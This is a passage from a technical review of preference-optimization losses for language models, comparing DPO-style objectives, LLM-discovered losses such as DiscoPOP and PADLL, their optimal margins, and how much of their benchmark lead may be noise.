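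Another group of methods keeps the reference model but changes how it enters the loss. f-DPO replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in RLHF with another f-divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes it as DPO with the derivative f′ in place of the logarithm. Let t be the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The loss uses f′(t) for the chosen answer minus f′(t) for the rejected answer. With the usual divergence, f′(t) is log t plus a constant, so the difference is the margin. With the divergence taken in the opposite direction, f′(t) is −1/t, and the difference depends on more than the margin.

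For the example pair, the chosen answer's log-ratio is 8 and the rejected one's is −4, so the difference is exp(4) − exp(−8), or about 54.6. A second pair with log-ratios of 12 and 0 has the same margin of 12, but its difference is about 1. Under f-DPO only the first pair counts as almost settled, because training hasn't yet lowered the probability of the second pair's rejected answer. None of the seven discovered losses transforms the two answers separately in this way. GPT-4's reinforced-margin proposal did treat them separately, but it kept the logarithm.

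Sun and colleagues score both answers with a separate reward model and train u toward the difference in scores, instead of always upward. One version of the loss is the squared distance between u and this target. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, with probabilities q = σ(target) and σ(u). Differentiating the second version gives the pair weight q − σ(u). If the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, then q = 0.88, and the weight is 0.38 at u = 0 and falls to zero at u = 2.

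Several known losses are special cases. An infinite target gives DPO, a fixed finite target gives cDPO, and the squared version with a target of 1/2 gives IPO. SimPO fits only when C = 0 and the reference "model" has a log-probability proportional to the answer's length, which isn't a valid probability distribution. For any fixed positive target, both versions are convex in u and have a negative slope at u = 0, so each pair's loss belongs to the GPO family, and the reward model determines which member it is.

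The same framework extends to several answers per prompt by replacing the coin flips with a distribution over all the answers, so the gradient for one answer depends on the scores of the others. The squared version, which compares each answer to the average of the rest, has the same gradient as RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method. This loss depends on the batch, but the batch contains only answers to the same prompt, so the average is a baseline for how well the model does on that prompt.

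### Sorting the wider families

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tries to decide such questions mechanically. His algorithm, Opal, describes a preference method as a sequence of three operations on a margin: adding a term, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic loss. A method is reducible if

- every added term is a difference between two scores, one per answer
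- every weight depends on the prompt alone
- every function is strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls.

Opal reduces such methods to a standard form and treats those with the same form as equivalent. For methods that can't be reduced, it returns a witness, an example that anyone can check. Gaikwad sorted 33 methods this way. Ten, including DPO, cDPO and rDPO, share one form. Eight can't be reduced, including KTO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which was used to train DeepSeek-R1. KTO can't be reduced because it weights two pairs for the same prompt differently, depending on where the answers lie relative to a reference point. GRPO can't be reduced because it subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation, so the same pair can get different weights in different groups.

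By these rules AQFL belongs with GRPO, and its two pushes of 0.49 and 0.66 on the example pair are the kind of witness that Opal produces. PFL belongs with KTO, since two pairs with the same margin can get different weights. Gaikwad's list of mechanisms that make a method truly different therefore already included both ways in which GPT-4's losses use more than one pair's margin. None of the seven losses uses the other two mechanisms on his list, which are losses on single tokens and training on whole sampled answers.

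AQFL is only partly like GRPO. GRPO's group contains answers to one prompt, so the group's average and spread measure how hard the prompt is and how much the answers differ. AQFL's two pairs come from unrelated prompts, so the spread of their margins depends mostly on which pairs the shuffling put together.

Opal's verdicts also need care, for three reasons.

The test does not depend on the size of the effect. AQL fails it for the same reason as GRPO, although AQL's batch term moves the threshold by at most 0.00025.

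Gaikwad's rule about monotone functions excludes IPO and SLiC, although Gaikwad's table lists both as reducible. IPO fails the rule because the squared loss rises beyond u = 1, and SLiC fails because the hinge loss is flat there. DiscoPOP also fails, because it rises between its two turning points. If the rule is read loosely enough to admit IPO and SLiC, it is unclear whether DiscoPOP passes too.

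Gaikwad treats two losses as equivalent if they give the same ranking of answers and the same ideal decisions, even if they train a model differently. cDPO therefore falls in the same class as DPO, although cDPO reduces a pair's margin once it is large enough and DPO never does.

Two other frameworks extend the GPO family less radically. *Mind the Gap* (2026) puts a shift and a scale inside any convex loss Φ, which gives Φ(w·u − γ) when the margin is the score difference. It treats IPO as a squared loss with the shift built in. If w and γ are constant, this is still a margin loss, and a positive w keeps it convex. GPT-4's first proposal, DPO with 0.1 subtracted from the margin, is an example with γ = 0.005. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) builds a loss from any strictly convex function h. It proves that if the model is flexible enough, the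 best model is the same for every h, and h affects only the weight each pair gets during training.

### A later search with separate weights

In 2026, researchers used a language model to write preference losses for networks that solve routing and scheduling problems, such as finding the shortest tour through 100 cities. The search space deliberately included batch-dependent losses. A network samples many solutions to one problem, and each solution has a known objective value. Any two solutions with different values form a preference pair, so no human labels are needed.

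Two hand-designed methods were the baselines. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the costs into plain preferences and gives every pair the same weight. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs each solution with the best one in the sample and multiplies the gap between their log-probabilities by the ratio of their costs, so a large cost difference makes the loss steeper.

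The later search splits an objective into two programs, one that computes a loss for a pair and one that computes the pair's weight relative to all the solutions sampled for that problem. Both hand-made objectives are special cases. The language model writes the two programs in stages instead of together, and automatic checks on their behavior reject unsuitable programs before any training. Programs that pass get a short training run, and only the selected objectives get a full one. Lu and colleagues' test mainly checked that the code ran and returned one value per pair. A check that the first gradient step raises the margin would have rejected GPT-4's miscoded label smoothing, its certainty-scaled loss and DiscoPOP.

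The objective found for the tour problem shows how the two parts interact. For a pair of solutions, let d be the cost difference and Δ the log-probability of the better solution minus that of the worse one. The pair's loss is

L(α·Δ·(1 − b·q)), with q = d/(1 + d),

where α is a positive constant, b is a constant between 0 and 1, and the code limits the number inside L to a fixed range. There is no reference model, so Δ is a current preference, like the gap in PFL. For a given pair, 1 − b·q is a constant, and the loss is DPO's logistic function with a β specific to that pair. A larger cost difference makes this β smaller, which is the opposite of what BOPO does.

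The limit on the range works like the upper bound of the Savage loss. When the model favors the worse solution strongly enough, the pair no longer contributes a gradient through this term. The objective therefore lies outside the GPO family even if all pairs have the same cost difference.

The weight is the product of two ratios, again limited to a fixed range. The first is d divided by a measure of the spread of the costs in the sample, and the second is the size of Δ divided by the standard deviation of the log-probabilities. This is closer to GRPO than to DBAQL, because all the solutions in the sample are for the same problem.

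When the model favors neither solution in a pair, Δ is zero and so is the product. The pair then gets the lowest weight the range allows, however large its reward difference is. In the routing example from the section on reweighting, this happens to a pair that differs by 10 in reward, although one would want it to count for more than the other pair, which differs by only 0.01.

The results were still good on average. The table gives the percentage excess cost over a reference solver. The search used 100-city and 15×15 problems, but no 1,000-city problems.

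| Objective | Tours, 100 cities | Tours, 1,000 cities | Job scheduling, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.174 | 10.64 | 36.84 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1.148 | 17.84 | 8.11 |
| Discovered loss, equal weights | 0.125 | 9.71 | 8.30 |
| Discovered loss and weights | 0.088 | 9.40 | 7.63 |

The full objective had the lowest cost of the preference-based methods in all twelve settings (four kinds of problem at three sizes each). Without the discovered weights, the discovered loss did slightly worse than BOPO on the 15×15 scheduling problems, so the full objective's advantage there depended on the weights.

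A separate comparison tested the discovered loss and Pan and colleagues' loss, each with the discovered weights and with equal weights. On 100-city tours, replacing only Pan and colleagues' loss shortened the average tour by 0.0039, replacing only the equal weights shortened it by 0.0011, and replacing both shortened it by 0.0067, more than the sum of the separate gains. On a flow-shop scheduling problem, the corresponding gains were 0.260, 0.201 and 0.300, so the gains from the loss and the weights mostly overlapped.

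For tours through 100 cities, the results of the discovered objective and Pan and colleagues' simpler one differ by less than a tenth of a percent. The clearest gain on the tour problem came at 1,000 cities. Tour lengths in these experiments are exact, and a better objective produces shorter tours, whereas Lu and colleagues had to rely on another model's grades for 80 questions.

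## What each loss teaches at its optimum

Two losses can weight pairs differently throughout training and still be minimized by the same model. Finding that model requires the loss's formula and the share of people who prefer each answer.

### The optimal margin

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Let η be the share of people who prefer A, and let u be the scaled margin of A over B. The expected loss is the one from the calibration test, with η in place of p,

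η·f(u) + (1 − η)·f(−u),

and the optimal margin is the u that makes it lowest. If f is smooth, the slope is zero there, which gives

η·f′(u) = (1 − η)·f′(−u).

People who prefer A push the margin u up with a total weight of −η·f′(u), and people who prefer B push it down with a total weight of −(1 − η)·f′(−u). The pushes balance when the pair weight at −u, divided by the pair weight at u, equals the odds o = η/(1 − η). For the exponential loss, this ratio is exp(u)/exp(−u) = exp(2u), so the optimal margin is half the logarithm of the odds. For the logistic loss, the ratio is exp(u), so the optimal margin is the logarithm of the odds. If 80% of people prefer A, the odds are 4, and the optimal margin is 0.69 for the exponential loss and 1.39 for the logistic loss.

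Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos list the formulas for the logistic, exponential, squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses. The other entries below come from solving the balance condition for Tang and colleagues' version of the Savage loss and for GPT-4's code. The PADLL entry uses the continuous curve that gradient training follows, and the AQL entry fixes the batch-dependent m at 0.5.

| Loss | Optimal margin when η is above 0.5 | At η = 0.8 | The same as ρ, at β = 0.05 | At η = 0.5 |
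|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log o | 1.39 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Savage | log o | 1.39 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Exponential | ½·log o | 0.69 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 2η − 1 | 0.60 | 12 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2η − 1 | 0.60 | 12 | 0 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 20 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| CELL | x²(x + 2)/(2x + 1) = o, with x = exp(u) | 0.82 | 16.5 | 0 |
| DiscoPOP | log((o + √(o² + 4o))/2) | 1.57 | 31.5 | ±0.48 |
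| PADLL | log(2o) | 2.08 | 41.6 | ±0.69 |
| AQL | 1, for η up to 0.83 | 1 | 20 | ±1 |

Once the margins in a batch have spread, DBAQL is almost the same as DPO, and its optimal margin at η = 0.8 is 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25. PFL and AQFL have no single optimal margin, because the optimum depends on the reference model or on the other pair in the batch.

CELL's optimum lies between those of the two losses it combines, the logistic and the exponential. DiscoPOP blends the same two losses, but its optimum of 1.57 is above both. At positive margins, DiscoPOP uses the exponential weight, exp(−u), which is the larger of the two upward weights. For people who prefer B, the margin is negative and DiscoPOP is the logistic loss, which has the smaller of the two downward weights.

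### Different formulas with the same optimum

The logistic and Savage losses have the same optimal margin at every η, although only the logistic loss is convex. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos showed that a designer can choose the lowest expected loss at each η separately from the link between η and the optimal margin, and that these two choices determine f. For the Savage loss, they took the lowest expected loss, η(1 − η), from least squares and the link from logistic regression. Replacing η(1 − η) with any other smooth, symmetric and strictly concave curve gives another loss with the same link, so infinitely many formulas share DPO's optimum.

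In their original scaling, where v is half of u, the optimal margin at η = 0.8 is 0.69, the same as for the exponential loss. Adjusting β cancels a constant factor like this. For example, the exponential loss at β = 0.025 and DPO at β = 0.05 have the same optimal ρ for every η, because both scaled optima are multiples of log o. DPO's optimal margin is 2.3 times IPO's at η = 0.8 but 4.7 times IPO's at η = 0.99, so no choice of β makes IPO's optimal ρ match DPO's for every η.

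Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value. Here, that means η can be recovered from the optimal margin u. η is σ(u) for the logistic and Savage losses, σ(2u) for the exponential loss and (1 + u)/2 for the squared loss. Calibration is weaker because it concerns only the margin's sign. The hinge loss is calibrated, but its optimal margin is 1 whether the majority is 51% or 99%. AQL has the same limitation up to a majority of 83%, because its push drops abruptly at the hinge's corner. Tang and colleagues point out that losses that agree on the sign of a preference can still give very different sizes.

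### Evenly split pairs

If people are evenly split between two responses, the expected loss at margin u is the average of f(u) and f(−u). For a convex f, this average is never below f(0), because zero is the midpoint between u and −u, so a margin of zero minimizes the expected loss. A margin of zero also minimizes it for the Savage loss, which is not convex.

DiscoPOP has two minimizers, one on each side of zero. Once u is more than about 0.3, its blending weight has almost finished switching, so the loss is exp(−u) for the people who prefer A and log(1 + exp(u)) for the people who prefer B. With equal numbers of each, the pushes balance when

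exp(−u) = σ(u).

Substituting x for exp(u) gives x² = x + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618. The optimal margins are its logarithm, 0.48, and, by symmetry, −0.48. The expected loss is 0.790 at these two points and 0.847 at zero, which is a local maximum.

At β = 0.05, a scaled margin of 0.48 is a margin ρ of 9.6. The model's odds of giving one answer over the other are then about 15,000 times the reference model's, even though people have no preference between the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.48 would mean that 62% of people prefer the higher-reward answer. The formula doesn't determine which answer gains, since that depends on chance, such as batch order, and on what the model learns from other pairs.

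PADLL and AQL also move evenly split pairs away from a zero margin. PADLL halves the weight of pairs with negative margins, so once the model favors A, the people who prefer B count half as much. A 50–50 split then acts like a 2-to-1 majority, and the margin settles at log 2, or 0.69. Under AQL it settles at 1, because AQL pushes harder as the margin rises toward the hinge's corner. CELL is convex and keeps the margin of evenly split pairs at zero.

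DiscoPOP's optimal margin also jumps when the majority changes. If the share who prefer A rises from 49% to 51%, the optimal ρ goes from −10.2 to 10.2 under DiscoPOP, but only from −0.8 to 0.8 under DPO. Labels are probably least reliable near ties, so the jump looks like a disadvantage.

A loss that is not minimized at zero for an even split could have an advantage when an adversary can slightly alter a classifier's inputs, because outputs close to zero are easy to flip. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved that a continuous margin loss can be calibrated in this setting only if zero is not a minimizer at an even split, which rules out every convex loss. A loss that meets this condition is calibrated there if it is also calibrated in the ordinary sense, never increases with the margin, and strictly decreases near zero.

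Both AQL with m fixed and the curve that training follows under PADLL meet all these conditions. Zero is not a minimizer for DiscoPOP either, but the loss rises near zero. For preference training, the corresponding benefit would be a ranking that survives small changes in wording, which Lu and colleagues neither propose nor test. Meunier and colleagues caution that calibration in the adversarial setting does not necessarily guarantee good classifiers.

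### DiscoPOP's optimum has the right sign

Because DiscoPOP is not convex, we cannot tell whether it is calibrated from its upward slope at zero alone. We have to compare the whole curve on both sides of zero.

For any positive number v, the expected loss at v minus the expected loss at −v is

(2η − 1)·(f(v) − f(−v)).

When most people prefer A, the positive margin is better whenever f(v) is below f(−v). This holds for every positive v if f always falls, as it does for AQL and the PADLL curve. Both also slope downward at zero, so they are calibrated.

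For DiscoPOP, f(v) is below f(−v) only when v exceeds 0.208, a margin ρ of about 4.2. That rules out any minimizer below −0.208, but leaves the values from −0.208 to 0. These can be compared with the single point u = 0.48:

| Share who prefer A | Lowest expected loss for u from −0.208 to 0 | Expected loss at u = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.809 | 0.790 |
| 100% | 0.786 | 0.618 |

At a fixed margin, the expected loss is linear in η. Since u = 0.48 has a lower expected loss than each of these margins at both η = 50% and η = 100%, it also has a lower expected loss at every η in between. DiscoPOP's global minimizer therefore has the right sign whenever there is a majority, so the loss is calibrated. This shows that a non-convex loss can be calibrated without a downward slope at zero.

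Training might not reach the global minimizer, however. Every margin starts at zero, where the slope of DiscoPOP's expected loss is (2η − 1) × 0.78. At η = 0.8 the slope is +0.47, so a pair with its own independent margin would move toward the answer that 20% of people prefer. It would settle at u = −0.14, a margin of −2.8, where the expected loss is 0.801, compared with 0.518 at the global minimum. Whatever the size of the majority, there is a local minimum like this on the side of the minority's answer, and the model needs the influence of other pairs to avoid or escape it.

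*Fisher Consistent Loss Functions and Applications* describes a broad class of potentially non-convex losses and argues that even their local minimizers can give the best possible decisions. The Savage loss has no local minimum on the wrong side of zero margin. The ratio of its pair weights at −u and u is exp(u), which always rises with u, so the opposing gradients balance at only one margin. PADLL has a local minimum on the wrong side when the majority is below two thirds, and AQL has one when the majority is below about 56%. Both start training in the right direction, unlike DiscoPOP.

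### One label per pair

Most preference data sets contain each pair once, with one label. Lu and colleagues also trained on binary labels. If each pair had its own independent margin, η would be 1 for every pair and most of the differences in the table would disappear. The squared loss would still have an optimal margin of 1, and the hinge and truncated quadratic losses would reach their minimum at any margin of 1 or more. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses would have no finite optimum, and neither would CELL, DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQL.

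The six hand-made losses divide here as they did by the shape of their right-hand tails, and the summarization experiments of Tang and colleagues fit this division. They relabeled the data with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and trained smaller models with all six losses. At high β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the models closest to the reference, followed by the hinge loss, and then the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, which were about equal. Judging by the optimal margins at η = 0.8, the exponential loss (0.69) should have been close to the squared loss (0.60) and far from the logistic loss (1.39). The behavior of each loss at large margins therefore predicted the result better than its optimum when preferences are split.

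When the optimal margin is infinite, the margin a model reaches depends on when training stops. Suppose each pair's margin u changes only under that pair's own gradient, and the losses are scaled to have equal gradients at the start. Reaching u = 3 takes 11 units of time with the logistic loss, 19 with the exponential loss and 34 with the Savage loss. A model trained with the Savage loss would therefore stop at smaller margins than one trained for the same time with DPO, which uses the logistic loss, even though the Savage and logistic losses have the same optimal margin for every η below 1.

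But pairs don't move independently, so η matters again. Suppose the model cannot tell ten pairs apart, such as ten comparisons of a bulleted answer with a plain one, and eight of the ten labels favor the bullets. The pairs have nearly the same direction ∇ρ, so their gradients add up as if ten people had labeled a single pair, and the balance condition applies with η = 0.8. If the labels are split five to five, DPO's optimum is at zero and DiscoPOP's optima are at ±0.48. A model trained with DiscoPOP could therefore develop a strong habit even when people are evenly split on a matter of taste. The benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used don't measure this.

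Pairs that share an answer also constrain each other. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, 80% of people prefer A to B, and 80% prefer B to C. The odds multiply, so 16 people prefer A to C for each one who doesn't. A model's margins must add up as reward differences do, so the margin of A over C is the margin of A over B plus that of B over C.

| Loss | Optimal margin, A over B | Sum of the two steps | Optimal margin, A over C |
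|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Squared | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| DiscoPOP | 1.57 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| PADLL | 2.08 | 4.16 | 3.47 |

Only losses with an optimal margin proportional to log o can reach all three optima at once. The others lead to a compromise. If the three comparisons are equally common, the squared loss gives margins of 0.49 for each step and 0.99 for A over C. Tang and colleagues describe this compromise more generally. Under the squared loss, an answer's best reward follows how often it is preferred, on average, to the other answers, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

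Results about optimal margins also assume that the model can reach them. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) raises this objection to earlier proofs that the hinge and logistic losses outperform the squared loss, because those proofs assume a class of models that is very rich or contains the optimum. In the search for new losses, each language model had about 110 updates to adjust parameters that all the pairs shared, so neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

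## Whether the discovered losses train better models

Different losses have different optimal margins, but developers can offset much of that difference by changing β or the length of training. A loss outside the GPO family therefore matters in practice only if it trains a model that the known losses can't match at any setting. Tang and colleagues compared the six hand-made losses across many settings, while Lu and colleagues compared their discovered losses mostly at one setting.

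### The known losses across a range of β

Tang and colleagues used the summarization data that they had relabeled with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. That model also served as the judge, so the labels and verdicts followed the same preferences. They trained models of at most 700 million parameters with each of the six losses for 20,000 steps, at many values of β and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they measured each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point and its win rate (the share of comparisons that the judge decided in its favor) against a strong model trained on the judge's verdicts.

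As a model diverged from its starting point, its win rate first rose and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimization. The curves of win rate against divergence were nearly the same for the six losses, peaking at similar win rates and divergences. Only the β needed to reach the peak differed. It was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others, although another passage in the paper puts the best β for the logistic loss at about 1.

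The right-hand tails of the losses explain this grouping better than their curvature at zero does. The squared and truncated quadratic losses stop raising a margin once it passes 1, so they need less restraint from β. Judged by curvature at zero, the exponential loss holds the model to the reference as strongly as the squared loss does, yet its best β was close to that of the logistic loss.

The Savage loss, which isn't convex, followed the same curve as the convex losses, so Tang and colleagues had already shown that a non-convex margin loss can train a model about as well as DPO.

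The researchers measured each win rate on only 256 prompts from the training set, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error (the typical chance error) of about 3 percentage points. The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak than the others, but Tang and colleagues warn that the difference may not be statistically significant. An advantage of one or two points, the size that Lu and colleagues report for DiscoPOP, would be too small to detect in this experiment.

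In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries. Almost all the losses did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. At β = 0.1 they were roughly even in head-to-head comparisons. For most of the losses, the best β was at least ten times lower than in the first experiment, so it depends on the data and the judge as well as the loss. Tang and colleagues conclude that choosing β well matters more than choosing among the losses.

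The losses also limited the models' divergence from the reference model in similar ways. Tang and colleagues tracked this divergence alongside the quadratic penalty meant to control it, which approximates each smooth loss near zero. With the squared loss and a large β, the penalty and the divergence rose together. With a small β, the model moved further from the reference model and the two were less closely linked. The other losses followed the same pattern, though the divergence varied slightly more with the logistic loss.

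### Held-out tests of the seven losses

Lu and colleagues tested their losses on three tasks not used in the search. The first, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 841 single-turn instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges the trained model's answer against one from either GPT-4 or the fine-tuned Gemma model before preference training. Because the judge tends to favor longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

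The second task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set. Lu and colleagues trained new models on about 8,000 pairs of summaries, with β still at 0.05. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 694 posts with the ones that people had preferred.

The table lists these results with each loss's MT-Bench score from the search and its relation to the GPO family. Win rates are percentages, followed by the standard errors Lu and colleagues report.

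| Loss | Relation to the GPO family | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | Same, length-controlled | TL;DR, against human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | member | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's model | member | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| SLiC | member | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 83.02 ± 1.29 |
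| Paired KTO | outside, batch-dependent | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 85.34 ± 1.18 |
| CELL | member | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| PADLL | outside, margin loss | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| DiscoPOP | outside, margin loss | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| AQL | outside, nearly a margin loss | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
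| AQFL | outside, batch-dependent | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| DBAQL | outside, batch-dependent | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| PFL | outside, uses the current preference | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

PADLL, AQFL and DiscoPOP beat Lu and colleagues' DPO model on AlpacaEval by 2.8, 2.4 and 2.0 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the leads are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4 standard errors. A gap of at least two standard errors in either direction arises by chance in about one in 20 comparisons, and PADLL's lead is the largest of seven. All the models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive than this one.

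The other four losses scored below DPO on AlpacaEval, although all seven had beaten it on MT-Bench. DBAQL, which ranked first in the search, ranked fifth on AlpacaEval. The rank correlation between the seven MT-Bench scores and the seven AlpacaEval win rates is 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

DBAQL's drop is hard to explain from its formula. Once the margins have spread, it is DPO with β = 0.056. Yet its length-controlled win rate against the fine-tuned Gemma model was 54.4%, compared with 63.3% for DPO. Either DBAQL's odd early updates have lasting effects, or two training runs with nearly the same loss function can end up nine points apart.

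The two DPO models give some support to the second explanation. In the length-controlled comparison with GPT-4, Hugging Face's DPO model scored 14.73, almost the same as DiscoPOP (14.78) and PADLL (14.89). In the length-controlled comparison with the fine-tuned Gemma model, it scored 59.9, 3.5 points below Lu and colleagues' DPO model. The standard errors of those two scores are only 0.4 and 0.3, but they reflect the limited number of questions and leave out the variation from retraining a model. DiscoPOP's 65.2 is the best result on this measure, and Lu and colleagues consider it the only significant difference among their top losses. Its lead over their DPO model is 1.8 points, about half the gap between the two DPO models.

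On the summaries, no discovered loss clearly beat DPO. PADLL was 0.3 points ahead and DiscoPOP 0.6 behind, with a standard error of about 1.5 for each difference. AQFL, which ranked second on AlpacaEval, was 3.2 points behind. After the length correction, DPO led with 82.8%, followed by DiscoPOP with 81.9%, while PADLL fell to 76.1%. Lu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.00 for these corrected figures, which is implausibly small for 694 summaries.

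AlpacaEval is probably a weaker test of the formulas than the summarization task is. Lu and colleagues describe a single training procedure for the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results, so they seem to have evaluated the same models on both. If so, a model that turned out well by luck would keep its advantage on AlpacaEval. The summarization task required new training runs, and the advantage disappeared there.

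### Family membership and scores

The four models in the table trained with losses from the GPO family (the two DPO models, SLiC and CELL) average an 11.0% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The six trained with discovered losses outside the family average 11.8%. With the length correction, the averages are 13.2% and 13.5%. On the summaries, the three family models with results average 85.9% and the six others 84.6%. These differences are too small to favor either group. AlpacaEval win rates vary more outside the family, from 8.15% to 14.07%, compared with 10.27% to 11.99% within it.

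Seven losses selected for high scores can't show how family membership affects training on average. Only one of them, CELL, belongs to the family, and any losses outside it that trained badly were less likely to reach the table. But DiscoPOP trained models about as good as DPO's even though it has a dip around a zero margin that pushes pairs the wrong way. A preference loss at β = 0.05 therefore doesn't need to be convex, or even slope downward at zero, to work.

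### The sweep of β on film reviews

Only the third task tests whether DiscoPOP can do something that known losses can't. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the film-review pairs with nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, using the formulas they had rewritten for the purpose. They used a sentiment classifier's score of the model's continuations as the reward and plotted it against the divergence from the reference model, much as Tang and colleagues had plotted win rates.

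At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP had a higher reward and a better divergence than DPO. At 0.5 and 1, its reward was still generally higher. This is the best evidence that DiscoPOP offers a better trade-off than DPO, but its advantage was smaller when Lu and colleagues added SLiC, AQFL and PADLL to the comparison, where they describe it as slightly ahead on reward at β = 0.05 and 0.1. Each point averages ten rounds of text generation, which reduces the noise from sampling the text but not the noise from training the model.

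The sweep is also an unreliable measure of how well the losses limit divergence from the reference model. Lu and colleagues report that divergence increased at high β for both DPO and DiscoPOP, although a larger β is supposed to reduce it.

DiscoPOP failed at both ends of the β range. At β = 0.01, where training seems to have got stuck left of the loss's peak, the model wrote mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model's outputs became NaN. Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex part produced a large gradient and that clipping could fix this. But DiscoPOP's slope with respect to u never exceeds 1 in size, the same limit as DPO's, and it reaches only about 0.8 in the dip.

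Numerical overflow is another possible cause. The code computes exp(−u) and then multiplies it by its blending weight. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−u) becomes infinite when u falls below about −88.7. The weight has rounded to zero by then, and infinity times zero gives "not a number", which spreads to every parameter. A margin of −36 would trigger this at β = 2.5, and a margin of −18 at β = 5. At β = 0.05 the margin would have to reach about −1,770, so the problem would never have appeared during the search.

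### How much of the lead is noise

DBAQL scores 0.090 higher than DPO on MT-Bench, the largest lead of the seven. This amounts to about 14 extra points across the test's 160 answers, each graded out of 10.

Four of the published scores come from essentially the same loss: the two DPO models (7.888 and 7.810), DPO with weights that depend on a pair's place in the batch (7.872), and DPO with a small constant subtracted from the margin (7.709). These scores average 7.820, with a standard deviation of 0.081. The DPO score that served as the baseline for the search is the highest of the four, so it may be high by chance.

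A rough calculation shows how many high scores noise of this size could produce in the search. If about 40 of the roughly 100 losses were exactly as good as DPO and their scores followed a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, each would have a 16% chance of scoring 7.900 or more and a 2.5% chance of scoring 7.978 or more. On average, chance alone would then produce six or seven losses at 7.900 or higher and one at 7.978 or higher, and the search produced seven and one.

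The figure of 40 is a guess, and four scores give only a rough standard deviation. The noise could be larger, since PADLL and its near-copy with a shifted switch differed by 0.33. The calculation also doesn't rule out that the discovered losses are better than DPO. Detecting a true difference as small as DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028 on MT-Bench, at two standard errors, would take about 65 training runs for each of the two losses. At 30 minutes a run, that is about 65 hours on the same eight processors, compared with the 50 hours that 100 searched losses would have taken.

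Another problem is that the search scored each loss only at β = 0.05. At that setting, CELL holds the model closer to the reference than DPO does at the start of training, so the difference in their scores partly reflects that restraint. The β came from a recipe designed for DPO, which may have favored the baseline. But GPT-4 tuned its formulas to that β over many attempts, while nobody adjusted DPO's β in response to the scores. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that giving each loss its own best β would remove much of the difference.

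Training time also affects how losses compare. In *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, the baseline DPO model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 37.95% after one pass through the data to 43.65% after three. SimPO gained less than half a point from the extra passes, so its lead over DPO shrank from 10 points to 5.

### When the same kind of search finds something

Like many automated discovery systems, the search by Lu and colleagues kept the candidates that scored best on a noisy test. Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, tested such winners on new data. They had a language model repeatedly edit programs that rank hotels for travel searches, and kept the programs that scored best on a small data set. They then scored the winners on 60,000 searches that the loop had never used. They used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hotels that people clicked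 or booked appear near the top of the first ten results.

In their first experiment, the language model could change only the training objective, as GPT-4 could in the search for preference losses. Scores on the small data set improved steadily, but on the new searches the best objective beat the program it had started from by 0.0002, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.76). A random search with the same budget did at least as well, and ordinary tuning of a standard method beat them all. Changing one component of an objective typically moved the score by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the measurement noise of ±0.007 to ±0.009.

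Better instructions didn't help the results generalize to new data. Giving the language model expert knowledge sped up the search, and detailed feedback on each candidate had no measurable effect. Enlarging the validation set from 1,600 to 6,000 searches halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on new data.

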